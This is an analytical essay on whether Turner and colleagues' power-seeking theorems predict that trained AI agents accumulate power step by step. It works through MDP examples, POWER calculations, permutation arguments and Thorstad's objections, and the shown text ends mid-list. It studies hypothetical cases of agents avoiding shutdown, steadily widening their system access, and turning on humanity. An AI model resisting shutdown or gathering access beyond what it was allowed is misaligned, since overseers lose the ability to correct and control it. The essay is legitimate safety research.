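# Do formal power-seeking theorems predict that trained AI agents will accumulate power step by step?

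## The question and the concepts needed to answer it

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about what goal-directed decision-makers tend to choose. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved the best-known result, which says that in environments with certain symmetries, most goals make it optimal to keep a range of options open. These theorems are relevant to an older worry that a capable AI system might gain control over its surroundings, and eventually over people, whatever job its makers gave it. How much a theorem adds to that worry depends on what one wants to predict.

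In one forecast, a company deploys a software agent to look after its data. In the first week the agent can read one database. In the second it gets permission to write to it, in the third a cloud account with a small budget, and in the fourth the right to start other agents. It keeps gaining a little more access each week, none of it alarming, until after a year it controls most of the company's systems. The question is whether a theorem about optimal policies supports this forecast.

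The forecast is that trained AI agents, with whatever quirks training left in them, will accumulate power, and will do so step by step. The theorems are about ideal decision-makers in a simplified world, which needs to be explained first.

### A decision problem with three states

Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP is a model with states, actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which an agent receives reward in the states it visits. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

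Suppose the software agent can be in three states. In Basic, it has its ordinary permissions. In Queue, it has applied for wider ones and can do nothing useful while it waits. In Full, it has the wider permissions permanently. From Basic, the agent can choose "stay", which keeps it there for another week, or "apply", which moves it to Queue. Queue leads only to Full, and Full leads only back to itself. Every transition has probability 1.

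A reward function attaches a number to each state. Let Basic be worth 1 a week, Queue 0 and Full 2. A policy is a rule for which action the agent takes in each state, and since only Basic offers a choice, there are two policies to compare. The discount rate, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes next week and 0.81 if it comes the week after. Starting in Basic, the two policies earn:

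- always stay: 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)
- apply at once: 1 + 0 + 2γ² + 2γ³ + … = 1 + 2γ²/(1 − γ)

A policy is optimal if no other policy earns more expected reward. At γ = 0.9, staying earns 10 and applying earns 17.2, so the patient agent applies. At γ = 0.4, staying earns about 1.67 and applying about 1.53, so the impatient agent stays. The two choices earn the same at γ = 0.5.

The patient agent applies because Full gives a higher reward than Basic and the wait is short. The calculation doesn't assume that the agent values permissions for their own sake. If we swap the rewards of Basic and Full, staying is optimal at every discount rate above zero. The theorem of Turner and colleagues is essentially a count over such swaps.

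In the example, the patient agent's permissions stay level, rise once when it reaches Full, and never rise again. The agent follows the same policy throughout, and in week fifty that policy keeps it in Full. If the example had ten levels of permission in a row, each a short wait from the last, the same sort of agent might have gained permissions step by step. The difference would come from the states and transitions that somebody wrote into the example.

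### Useful for a goal, and pursued

The idea behind the theorems predates them and is not mathematical. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives", including protecting themselves and acquiring resources. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His standard example is a chess robot. Survival is not one of its goals in itself, but it can't win games if someone unplugs it, and more computing power would help it win more of them.

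The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that some things would raise an agent's chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list includes survival, resources, better technology and the preservation of the agent's current goals.

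The word "implying" connects two claims that Thorstad (2026) separates in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The first, Goal Realization, is that certain things would help with many goals. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that many agents will in fact pursue those things. An agent with several goals can recognize that something is useful and still not pursue it. Money, for example, would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

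To conclude that an agent will take an action because it is useful, an argument needs a premise linking usefulness to behavior. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) supplies one by defining an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. The theorems make the same link by assuming optimality. An optimal policy in an MDP earns the most reward by definition, so the agent takes an action if it is the most useful one available, all things considered. A trained agent's policy comes from a learning process and need not be optimal for anything, so there is no such guarantee that the agent will take the most useful action.

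"All things counted" matters too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) isolates the part of the usefulness claim that holds without exception. Write Π₁ for the set of policies an agent can follow now and Π₂ for a larger set that contains all of them. If the old policies keep their values and cost nothing extra, then

sup over Π₂ of V(π) ≥ sup over Π₁ of V(π),

where V(π) is the expected value of following policy π and "sup" is the best attainable value (strictly, the least upper bound). Free extra options cannot hurt. They may not help either, since the sign is "at least" and not "more than", and real acquisitions are seldom free. They take time and may provoke a response. In the three-state example the price is one idle week, and for the impatient agent that is already too much.

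Bostrom accepts limits of this sort. He writes that agents that can't easily acquire or use resources may often find acquiring them not worth the effort, and that an agent that starts late may find that its competitors have taken everything. The length of the task is another limit. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that an agent sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stay in working order only until the coffee arrives. Broader goals give rise to subgoals with much longer horizons. If the company's agent has a job that ends on Friday, it has no reason under the thesis to collect access for next month.

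Thorstad observes that even Goal Pursuit doesn't specify how far an agent will go in pursuing a goal. Most people pursue money, but few rob banks for it, and fewer still try to take over the world. The weekly forecast needs both an amount and a timetable, and neither half of the thesis provides them.

### Three shapes for one curve

People who agree that "AI will seek power" may have quite different ideas of how an agent's power would change over time. "Power" here has its everyday sense of what an agent is able to bring about.

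One possible curve is gradual accumulation, in which power rises through many small acquisitions, as it does for the company's agent. Another is a threshold-triggered grab, in which the agent acquires little until some condition holds, such as its overseers no longer being able to stop it, and then acquires much at once. A third possibility is that the theorems imply nothing about the curve. This differs from predicting that power stays flat, because a single stolen server would refute that prediction, whereas a theorem with no implications for the curve is compatible with gradual growth, a sudden jump or no growth.

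Bostrom's paper contains material for all three. He suggests that a superintelligence without rivals would send out self-replicating probes and surround its home planet with a growing sphere of infrastructure. In a footnote, he says the growth rate might go roughly as the square of elapsed time at first, turn spiky as the probes reach nearby planets and solar systems, and become roughly linear as they fill the disc of the Milky Way. That shape comes entirely from where matter lies and how fast probes can travel. The agent's goal explains only why it wants more. Bostrom's conclusion describes a cliff instead. He imagines an agent that wants to compute decimals of pi and cooperates with people for as long as cooperation pays. If it found itself in a situation where it expected more decimals from destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". He also warns that shared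 instrumental reasons do not make an agent's specific actions easy to predict. These passages don't contradict each other, because they describe different circumstances, but the thesis alone is not enough to determine which one to expect.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, strengthens the argument that the theorems don't predict step-by-step accumulation. He defines power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities over outcomes, that an agent can bring about. He then proves that no ranking of situations by power can both cover every pair of options and predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. An agent satisfied by almost any outcome wants to avoid the few bad ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants better odds of the few good ones. In some choices these aims favor different options, so predicting the agent's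 choice requires knowing more about its goals. Tarsney adds that the argument that agents will seek power is more predictive for those with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. This gives less support to the weekly forecast, in which each gain is small.

The curves look the same if one compares only their endpoints. For example, if power is counted in servers, agent A might take one server a week for ten weeks, while agent B takes none for nine weeks and ten in the tenth. Both have 10 at the end of week ten, but at the end of week five A has 5 and B has none. An argument that establishes only the final 10 therefore supports A's path no better than B's. Turner and colleagues caution similarly that one of their own results covers where agents tend to end up but leaves open which actions take them there.

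The rewards along the way can separate the two. Suppose each server earns one unit of reward in every week that the agent holds it, including the week of acquisition, with no discounting. A's path earns 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 and B's earns 10, but an agent that took all ten servers in week one would earn 100. Omohundro (2013) similarly argues in *Rational agents have universal drives* that systems will prefer to acquire resources quickly, because they can then use them for longer and keep others from taking them first. Bostrom's statement of the thesis includes no such claim about timing. On its face, Omohundro's claim favours taking all the servers as soon as possible, so it explains neither A nor B. A's slow climb requires something that stops the agent from taking everything at once, and B's long wait requires something that makes taking servers early disadvantageous or impossible.

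The plot can mislead in two ways. The first is through the scale of its time axis. If an agent seizes ten servers at one per second, the system log shows ten steps but the weekly report shows a single jump, so "gradual" means little unless the interval is specified. The second is through the quantity on the vertical axis. Turner and colleagues define a formal quantity, POWER, as the normalised optimal value obtainable from a state, averaged over many reward functions. It is not a count of possessions, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also stresses. An eleventh server that opens up no new possibilities leaves POWER unchanged.

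### Two clocks

"Over time" has two meanings for a trained agent. During training, a learning process repeatedly adjusts the policy, and one can plot power-seeking against the number of adjustments. After deployment, one can plot the agent's power against the steps it takes in the world. At least in the simple case, the policy no longer changes after deployment, and the agent moves from state to state under it, as in the example with Basic and Full.

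An agent's power can grow gradually over training but suddenly within each deployment, or the reverse. Suppose developers save copies of an agent during training and test each copy in the same office. Each copy takes servers only in its first minute. The first takes one, the second two and the third three. The number of servers taken rises steadily over training, but within each deployment it jumps and then stays flat. Alternatively, training might produce no acquisition for a long time and then, within a few adjustments, a policy that collects one server a week.

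The weekly forecast is about time during deployment. A log of rising access would confirm it only if the same policy was running throughout. If the company replaced the underlying model every month, or let the agent keep learning at work, training may have caused some of the rise. The theorems about optimal policies don't model training. Their time steps are steps inside the MDP, and the policy is fully specified before the first step.

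### From the theorem to the forecast

To conclude from the theorem that a trained agent will gradually accumulate power, we need to check five things. The order matters because the later steps depend on the earlier ones.

1. What do the theorems prove about a single choice? They compare options at one point, for "most" reward functions, in a technical sense of "most" that counts rearrangements of reward. It is not the probability that training will produce an agent of a given kind.

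2. Can POWER rise along an agent's own path? A forecast of accumulation needs later states with more POWER than earlier ones. An agent could take the option with the most POWER at every turn and still have less each week, if all its options are shrinking.

3. Do single choices chain? Suppose most reward functions favour the larger option in week one, and most favour it in week two. The two majorities may consist of different reward functions, and then it does not follow that most favour it in both weeks.

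4. Does the result survive training? Turner and colleagues proved their results for optimal policies in finite MDPs and left learned policies to future work. Turner has since argued that reward is not what trained policies optimise, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) reads as a general caution against inferring from optimal policies to trained ones.

5. Which assumptions give the path its shape? Costs, limits on speed, the chance of getting caught and the size of the available steps all belong here. The weekly forecast needs a reason for the agent to take one more piece of access and also a reason for it not to take five.

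## What the theorems about optimal policies prove about one choice

Turner and colleagues illustrate their theorems with a small environment of eight states. The agent begins in a state we can call Start, where it can go left, go right or shut down, and it can never return there. Shutting down takes it to Off, which it can never leave. Going left takes it through L0 to a pair of states, L1 and L2. It can stay in L1 indefinitely, but from L2 it has to return to L1 on the next step. Going right takes it through R0 to another pair, R1 and R2, and it can stay in either of those or move between them.

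If you had to choose before knowing what you would want, you would probably go right. The theorems formalize this intuition as a claim about reward functions, but that claim is weaker than the word "most" suggests.

### What counts as an option

The hunch is that there are more options on the right, so we need a definition of an option. Turner and colleagues use visit distributions. A policy's visit distribution records how often the agent will be in each state if it follows that policy, where a visit t steps from now counts as γ^t of a visit:

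f(γ) = Σ γ^t E[e(s_t)], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here s_t is the state at step t, and e(s) is a list with a 1 for state s and a 0 for every other state. For the software agent that applies for wider permissions, the visit distribution at γ = 0.9 is 1 for Basic, 0.9 for Queue and 8.1 for Full. Multiplying each entry by the state's reward and summing gives 1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 8.1 × 2 = 17.2, the same value as before. The entries add up to 1/(1 − γ) for every policy, which is 10 here, so policies differ only in how they divide that total among the states.

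Turner and colleagues write F(s) for the set of visit distributions that some policy produces from state s. F(Off) has one member, because every policy leaves the agent in Off. F(L1) has two, because the agent can stay in L1 or alternate between L1 and L2. F(R1) has three, because the agent can stay in R1, alternate between R1 and R2, or move to R2 and stay there. Alternating between R1 and R2 is never strictly better than staying in whichever has the higher reward, so the proofs can ignore it as a "dominated" option.

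### POWER as an average over goals

How much is a set of options worth? Turner and colleagues start from the philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Write V\*(s, γ) for the most value that an agent with reward function R can get from state s. For a distribution D over reward functions, they define

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E is the average over reward functions from D. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't affect. The factor in front keeps the figure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1, and it puts POWER on the same scale as the reward for a single step.

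Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. In Off, the agent gets the same reward r forever, so V\* − R is γr/(1 − γ). Multiplying this by (1 − γ)/γ gives r, which is 1/2 on average, so Off has POWER 1/2.

From R1 the agent can settle in the better of two states, so its POWER is the expected maximum of two draws. The larger draw is below x only if both draws are, which has probability x². The larger draw therefore has density 2x, and its mean is the integral of 2x² from 0 to 1, or 2/3. L1's POWER is in between, at (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ = 0.9, because an agent that prefers L2 can be there only every other step.

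With n places to stay, all one step away, POWER would be n/(n + 1). The second place adds 1/6 and the eleventh adds less than 1/100.

One action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have, on average, at least as much POWER. The definition only compares actions and sets no level of POWER above which an agent counts as power-seeking.

All these figures depend on the uniform distribution. If we were certain that the agent gets reward only in Off, Off would have the maximum possible POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore need a way to compare states that doesn't depend on choosing one distribution.

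### What "most" means

The theorems rely on permuting rewards. The orbit of a reward function contains every version of it made by reassigning the same rewards to different states. For example, a reward function that gives 1 in one of eight states and 0 in the others has an orbit with eight members, one for each place the 1 could go. R1 has more POWER than Off if the 1 is in R1 or R2, and Off has more if the 1 is in Off. In the other five cases, the agent can't reach the reward from either state, so both have zero POWER.

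R1 wins by two to one with five ties, which is enough. An inequality holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly satisfy it as strictly satisfy the opposite inequality. Ties count for neither side, and the relation would hold even if the two sides had equal counts in every orbit.

The same definition covers distributions over reward functions, since one can permute a whole distribution. If the rewards are independent uniform draws, permuting them leaves the distribution unchanged. Its orbit therefore has a single member, and "most" reduces to the inequality 2/3 > 1/2.

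By Proposition 6.6, s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most bounded reward distributions, at every discount rate, if F(s) contains a copy of the undominated members of F(s′). F(s) contains a copy of a set of visit distributions if swapping some pairs of states, and leaving the rest alone, turns every member of the set into a member of F(s). Swapping L1 with R1 and L2 with R2 turns "stay in L1" into "stay in R1" and one alternation into the other. R1 also offers the option of settling in R2, which has no counterpart on the left, so the reverse relation fails.

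Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and a′, where the visit distributions available after a contain a copy of those available after a′. If the agent can't return to its present state after taking a′, then a seeks at least as much POWER as a′ for most bounded reward distributions. Separately, if the agent can reach the states beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those two actions now, then a is optimal at least as often as a′ for most reward distributions. Both results hold at every discount rate. Turner and colleagues suggest on this basis that a robot crossing a room will tend not to smash a vase straight away, because smashing it removes options.

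Going right satisfies both conditions against going left. But the two actions tie in the orbit of reward functions that give 1 to a single state and 0 to the others, because left is better when the rewarded state is L0, L1 or L2, right is better when it is R0, R1 or R2, and neither is better when it is Start or Off. If each state's reward is instead drawn independently from a uniform distribution, right is strictly more likely to be optimal.

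The definition of POWER does not guarantee that optimal agents seek it. Turner and colleagues give an example with uniform rewards in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3. As γ approaches 1, the first action is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. This can happen because POWER measures how well the agent can do on average across goals, while an action's probability of being optimal depends only on how many goals it is best for.

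### Patient agents and shutdown

The symmetries that these propositions require are hard to find, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, because a copy has to match the original in every visit and every delay. Their main theorem avoids this problem by setting γ = 1, where only long-run average reward matters, so what happens along the way makes no difference.

The theorem uses recurrent state distributions instead of visit distributions. A recurrent state distribution gives the long-run share of time that a policy spends in each state. Six of these distributions are possible from Start. The agent can end up spending all its time in Off, L1, R1 or R2, or half its time in each state of either room.

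Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of these end points, D and D′. It requires that D contain a copy of D′, and that no state in either set appear in any of the remaining undominated end points. For most reward distributions, policies that maximise average reward then end up in D at least as often as in D′. The theorem applies to the agent's next action only when two actions lead to separate sets of end points.

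Corollary 6.14 is the special case that matters for shutdown. A 1-cycle is a state in which the agent can stay forever. If the agent can be sure of reaching at least two 1-cycles, then for most reward distributions, ending up outside any given one is at least as likely to be optimal as ending up in it. If the agent can also reach a third, the reverse relation does not hold.

The proof is short when we know the reward function. Thorstad assigns a reward of 3 to Off, 2 each to L1 and L2, 1 each to R1 and R2, and 0 to the other three of the eight states. An agent with these rewards shuts down. If we swap the rewards of Off and R2, R2 has 3 and Off has 1, so the agent goes right and settles in R2.

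The same swap works on any reward function that makes Off strictly the best place to end up. R2 gets Off's higher reward, so Off is no longer best. Swapping again restores the original, so no two reward functions share a partner. Each reward function that favours Off therefore has its own partner that favours ending up elsewhere, and the first group can't outnumber the second.

There are 1,680 distinct ways to arrange Thorstad's eight rewards. Off is strictly the best final state in 321 of them, another state is strictly best in 1,210, and 149 are ties. The second count is nearly four times the first, but the corollary guarantees only that it is at least as large.

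Every result depends on such a pairing. Most of each longer proof shows that a suitable swap exists and that it leaves the agent's other options intact.

Turner and colleagues apply the corollary to the video game Pac-Man, keeping the rules of movement but dropping the usual score. In their example, a ghost will kill the player if it goes left, while other directions lead to thousands of possible end points. A patient agent therefore tends not to go left under most ways of assigning rewards to states. They model death as a terminal state that shows the final configuration of the game, so a later death leaves a different screen and counts as a different end point. The result therefore covers only avoiding this immediate death and doesn't show a general drive to survive.

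Shutdown works the same way if the model represents it as one terminal state. An agent might pass through an ordinary 1-cycle, as a robot might pause in the middle of a room and then move on. But an agent can't leave a terminal state, so a policy that ends up elsewhere has to avoid shutdown entirely.

### The step to resources is a conjecture

None of these results is about resources. "Extrapolating from our results", Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources when γ is near 1, to the detriment of other agents. The weekly forecast about the company's software agent is a claim about resources, so it depends on this conjecture and not on anything they prove.

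There are at least two gaps between the theorems and the conjecture. One is that the theorem about end points is proved only for γ = 1. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that strictly seeks POWER at γ = 1 still does so when γ is slightly lower. But Turner and colleagues leave proving the corresponding claim about optimality to future work.

The other gap is that the states in an MDP aren't labeled "holding more servers" or "having displaced a human". To apply the theorems to such states, someone has to build a model that includes them and then show that the larger holding opens up a copy of everything the smaller one does. Turner and colleagues also say they don't yet formally understand if, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

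### Avoiding shutdown and seeking control

Thorstad argues that the theorems support the wrong premise for an argument about catastrophe. That argument needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, his name for the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue some things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Avoiding shutdown matters at a later stage of the argument. It explains why people can't simply turn off an agent that is already trying to take over, but not why the agent was trying to do so.

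The formal definition of POWER also doesn't establish that an agent would disempower people. An agent gains POWER by getting into a better position to achieve whatever goals it might have. Thorstad points out that those goals could include benefiting humanity, drinking green tea or saving the whales. Thorstad also draws on work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow to question whether keeping options open requires taking resources from people. Disempowering people may also close options, by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

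I think this objection is right about the theorems, but it matters less for the weekly forecast than for predictions of catastrophe, because an agent could collect database permissions for a year without wanting to disempower anyone. The objection still applies to the weekly forecast in one way, since the theorems don't show that an agent that keeps its options open will also take things.

### Dreamland

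Suppose we replace Off with a large network of states called Dreamland. Once inside, the agent can stay where it is or move to any other state in Dreamland in one step, but it can never leave. It does only harmless internal work there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. By Proposition 6.9, entering Dreamland is then optimal for most reward functions when compared with going left or right.

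Thorstad, who invented the example, uses it to pose a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, then telling them about it is an easy technical fix for the danger. If they wouldn't, because a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep are much alike, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents want, and it was equally poor when Off was a single state.

The second possibility seems far more likely to me, and it is more damaging. With a hundred states in Dreamland and independent uniform rewards, the best place to stay would be in Dreamland about 97 times in 100. That figure assumes that the rewards for the fourteenth sheep and the fifteenth are unrelated. If the agent cares about what happens outside, all hundred states are worth the same to it, and Dreamland is equivalent to shutdown, only drawn with more states. The theorem still holds for the full orbit, but hardly any of its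 members resemble the goals we had in mind.

A modeller could also accidentally create something like Dreamland by recording what the office looked like when the agent shut down, much as Pac-Man's final screen records the game. Off then becomes many states, one for each configuration of the office. Corollary 6.14 applies to each of these states separately. Concluding that the agent tends to avoid shutdown altogether would require Theorem 6.13 and a copy of the entire set of shutdown states among the other end points.

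### Permuted values and actual values

Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent whose rewards favour Off maximises those rewards, not permutations of them, so it is unclear why it should matter that most permutations favour something else. Presumably it matters because the agent could easily have ended up with one of those permutations if its designers had made slightly different choices.

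Thorstad doubts this, using himself as an example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values gives a person who thinks robbery is mildly good and helping is terrible, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 reduces the share of permutations in which helping is the best option from 1 in 2 to 6 in 24, but listing more crimes doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

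The best reply is that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, we have no reason to think one arrangement of rewards more likely than another, so equal weights are a fair place to start. Turner and colleagues make roughly this argument when they write that, without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking when the conditions of their theorems hold.

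The reply doesn't even require complete ignorance. The proof pairs each reward function that favours the smaller option with one that favours the larger. If the function favouring the larger option is at least as probable as the other function in every pair, the larger option is at least as likely to be favoured overall, whatever the probabilities of the unpaired functions.

But designers try to break this condition. A company that wants to be able to turn its agent off will try to avoid the partners that make the agent resist. Turner and colleagues grant that we have prior information, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they add that finding one without bad incentives may be hard. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that this difficulty needs a separate argument. Without one, we learn at most that designers should exercise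 some judgment.

Suppose there are a thousand places to stay, and shutdown is one of them. If their rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, the odds against shutdown being best are 999 to 1. To make the odds about even, designers would have to make each reward function that favours shutdown a thousand times as likely, relative to the others. A large number of places to stay could therefore be a serious obstacle even for careful designers. But that number is also what Dreamland gives us most reason to distrust, because it depends on how somebody divided the world into states.

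I therefore treat the theorems as a reason not to assume that an unexamined goal is compatible with shutdown. They don't give the probability that a particular agent will resist shutdown.

### Checking whether a theorem applies

Even when the conclusion seems natural, we can apply one of these theorems only if we name the choice, the two sets of options and the permutation that maps one set into the other.

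The software agent from the beginning chooses between staying in Basic and applying for wider permissions. Proposition 6.9 doesn't cover this choice, because applying involves a week in Queue and no permutation can remove that week. At γ = 1 the wait no longer matters, and the end points are "Basic forever" on one side and "Full forever" on the other. The permutation that swaps Basic with Full shows that each side contains a copy of the other, so the theorem for this case favors neither. Wider permissions that lead to only one end point have no advantage, whatever that end point is called.

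Now suppose that wider permissions would let the agent settle permanently into either of two new jobs. Applying can then lead to two end points, while not applying leads only to Basic. The permutation swaps Basic with one of the new jobs. If the three end points have different rewards, applying is best in two thirds of the ways to assign those rewards to the end points.

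## Whether an agent's POWER can rise along its own path

In the eight-state environment, an agent that goes right from Start seeks more POWER than one that goes left, but it still ends up with less POWER than it had at Start. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, POWER is about 0.81 at Start, where every end point is still available. It falls to 0.67 if the agent goes right, 0.58 if it goes left and 0.50 if it shuts down.

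The theorems compare the POWER of two states the agent might enter next, 0.67 and 0.58. Predicting accumulation requires comparing the agent's POWER at two different times, 0.81 and 0.67.

### Patient agents cannot expect a gain

For a given reward function, let g(s) be the best long-run average reward an agent can get starting from state s. It follows from the definitions that as γ approaches 1, the reward in any single state stops mattering, and POWER(s) approaches the average of g(s) over reward functions.

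1. Suppose the agent in s takes some action a, lands in a state s′ and then does as well as possible from there. The first step has no weight in an infinite average, so this plan earns the expected value of g(s′).
2. The best plan from s earns at least as much as this one. Therefore g(s) ≥ E[g(s′)], where E averages over the states to which a might lead.
3. Averaging both sides over reward functions gives POWER(s) ≥ E[POWER(s′)].

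The action a was arbitrary, so the inequality holds whether the agent acts optimally, badly or at random. Applying it at each later state shows that expected POWER never rises from one step to the next. This result holds for every bounded distribution over reward functions, whereas the theorems about single choices hold only for most permutations of a distribution.

Step 1 has one gap, because the plan might require action a on the agent's first visit to s and a different action later, whereas a policy in an MDP prescribes the same action every time. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) closes this gap with a standard theorem that such plans can't beat the best fixed policy in a finite MDP. He also proves that if an agent can stay where it is, staying seeks at least as much POWER as any other action when γ = 1, and concludes that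 such an agent can't expect any action to increase its POWER.

If every action has a certain outcome, a patient agent's POWER can't rise along any path. If rewards are also drawn independently from a continuous distribution, its POWER falls exactly when it can no longer reach an end point that would have been best for some reward function. In this sense, leaving luck aside, a newborn has at least as much POWER as the adult it will become, because every life still open to the adult was also open to the newborn.

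The limit applies only to expected POWER, so a lucky agent's POWER can still rise. Suppose a company tosses a coin to decide which of two projects its software agent will join. One project offers nine permanent jobs and the other offers one. With uniform rewards, the agent has POWER 0.90 in the first project and 0.50 in the second, so before the toss it has the average, 0.70. Half of such agents gain 0.20 and half lose 0.20. Someone who studied only the agents on the larger project would see POWER rise every time and might conclude that the agents tend to gain it.

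### A rise that comes from waiting

When γ is below 1, POWER can rise without any luck. For example, an agent at a hub might be able to move in one step to any of nine terminal states. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, POWER at the hub is the expected maximum of nine draws, or 0.90, at every discount rate.

Now put a corridor in front of the hub, so that the agent has to take one forced step to get there. In the corridor state, POWER is

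(1 − γ) × 0.5 + γ × 0.90.

The first term is there because the agent has to spend its next step in the hub, where the reward averages 0.5. At γ = 0.9 the sum is 0.86. A second corridor state, two steps from the hub, has POWER 0.824. In general, a state k steps before the hub has POWER 0.5 + 0.4γ^k, which follows from a formula for forced delays in Turner's dissertation.

| Position | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1 |
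|---|---|---|---|
| 52 steps before the hub | 0.502 | 0.737 | 0.90 |
| 10 steps before | 0.639 | 0.862 | 0.90 |
| 2 steps before | 0.824 | 0.892 | 0.90 |
| 1 step before | 0.860 | 0.896 | 0.90 |
| At the hub | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.90 |
| In a terminal state | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.50 |

The agent in the corridor acquires nothing and makes no choices. It only moves closer to a choice that was always ahead of it. Yet at γ = 0.9 its POWER keeps rising, slowly at first and then faster. If each step is a week, the rise lasts a year and resembles the forecast about the software agent. The last two steps add 0.076 to POWER at γ = 0.9, about 0.008 at γ = 0.99 and nothing at γ = 1.

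Then the agent chooses a terminal state, and its POWER drops to 0.50 whatever its reward function. Turner compares this to a consumer who earns money to spend it. His own example is a policy that seeks as much POWER as possible in one state and as little as possible in the next.

Proposition 5.5 of Turner and colleagues limits the difference in POWER between two states that can each reach the other in one step with certainty. If all rewards lie between b and c, the difference is at most (c − b)(1 − γ). With rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99.

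The agent can't walk back down the corridor, so the proposition as stated doesn't cover it. But half of the proof needs only a certain step from s to s′. In that case

POWER(s) ≥ (1 − γ)b + γ POWER(s′),

because the agent in s can always take the step, and the worst that can happen on arrival is a reward of b. Rearranging gives a rise of at most (1 − γ)(POWER(s′) − b), which is never more than (c − b)(1 − γ). So the proposition's limit applies to any gain from a certain step, even if the agent can't reverse it.

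If the rewards are independent uniform draws, we can replace b with their average, 0.5. The limit on the last step into the hub is then 0.1 × (0.90 − 0.5) = 0.04, which equals the rise from 0.86 to 0.90. When steps are deterministic, POWER cannot climb to 0.90 faster than it does along a corridor, where the agent has no choices.

A small limit per step doesn't guarantee a small total. Over k deterministic steps, the limit becomes (c − b)(1 − γ^k), which is about 0.41(c − b) for 52 steps at γ = 0.99. The limit grows with the length of the path relative to the agent's patience, so an agent that barely discounts rewards a year away can gain little POWER by waiting a year.

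### POWER on a grid

The effect of position is easier to see in a gridworld, a board of cells on which an agent can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. To estimate POWER in a cell, one can draw many reward functions at random, compute the optimal value for each and take the average. Turner's bound on the sampling error implies that, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, 10,000 draws put the estimate within 0.02 of the true POWER with probability above 99.9%.

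On a three-by-three board, the centre has more POWER than a corner unless the discount rate γ is 1. When γ is close to 0, only the next step counts, so POWER is the expected maximum reward over the cells the agent can occupy next. There are three such cells from a corner, four from the middle of an edge and five from the centre, which gives POWER of 0.75, 0.80 and 0.83. At this discount rate, an agent that walks from a corner to the centre gains POWER at each of its two steps. At γ = 1, the agent can settle in the best of all nine cells wherever it starts, so POWER is 0.90 everywhere.

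Calculations for a larger maze, with rewards drawn independently and uniformly, show the same pattern. At γ = 0.01, POWER is highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends, and a junction's position in the maze hardly matters. Two junctions that each offer four immediate options have about the same POWER, although one is at least ten steps from the far corner and the other is within seven steps of every cell. At γ = 0.99, the second junction has more POWER than the first, and POWER peaks at a few cells near the middle of the maze. An irregular board of 220 cells shows the same change between γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99.

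A heat map can make these peaks look larger than they are, particularly if its colours run from the lowest value on the board to the highest. Neighbouring cells can reach each other in one step, so by Proposition 5.5 their POWER differs by at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99. For cells seven steps apart, the difference is at most 0.07.

The maps contain a computed value for each cell. Nobody trained an agent to produce them, and they don't show where agents go. An optimal agent heads for the cells that its own reward function favours. On the small board, if γ is close enough to 1, it ends up in whichever cell has the highest reward, which is the centre in one case out of nine and a corner in four. An agent that starts in the centre therefore usually leaves the cell with the most POWER and never comes back.

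### Learning without acquiring

So far we have assumed that the agent knows exactly how its world works. Turner and colleagues point out that this assumption makes POWER behave oddly for anyone with limited knowledge. For example, some policy has you buying the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say you have the power to win the lottery.

In an appendix, they therefore define a suboptimal version of POWER. It replaces the best policy for each reward function with the policy the agent would come up with, given what it knows. The rest of the definition stays the same, including the average over reward functions.

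Their example has five terminal states and 10^(10^10) actions. From the starting state, half of the actions lead left and half lead right. On the left, half lead to the first terminal state and half to the second. On the right, one action leads to the third, another leads to the fourth, and all the rest lead to the fifth. An agent that explores at random will soon find the first, second and fifth, but it has practically no chance of finding the third or fourth.

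They compare three stages of knowledge at γ = 1, with independent rewards:

- An agent that knows nothing acts at random. Its suboptimal POWER is the average of one draw, or 0.50 if rewards are uniform.
- An agent that knows how to reach three of the terminal states can pick the best of them, which is worth the expected maximum of three draws, or 0.75.
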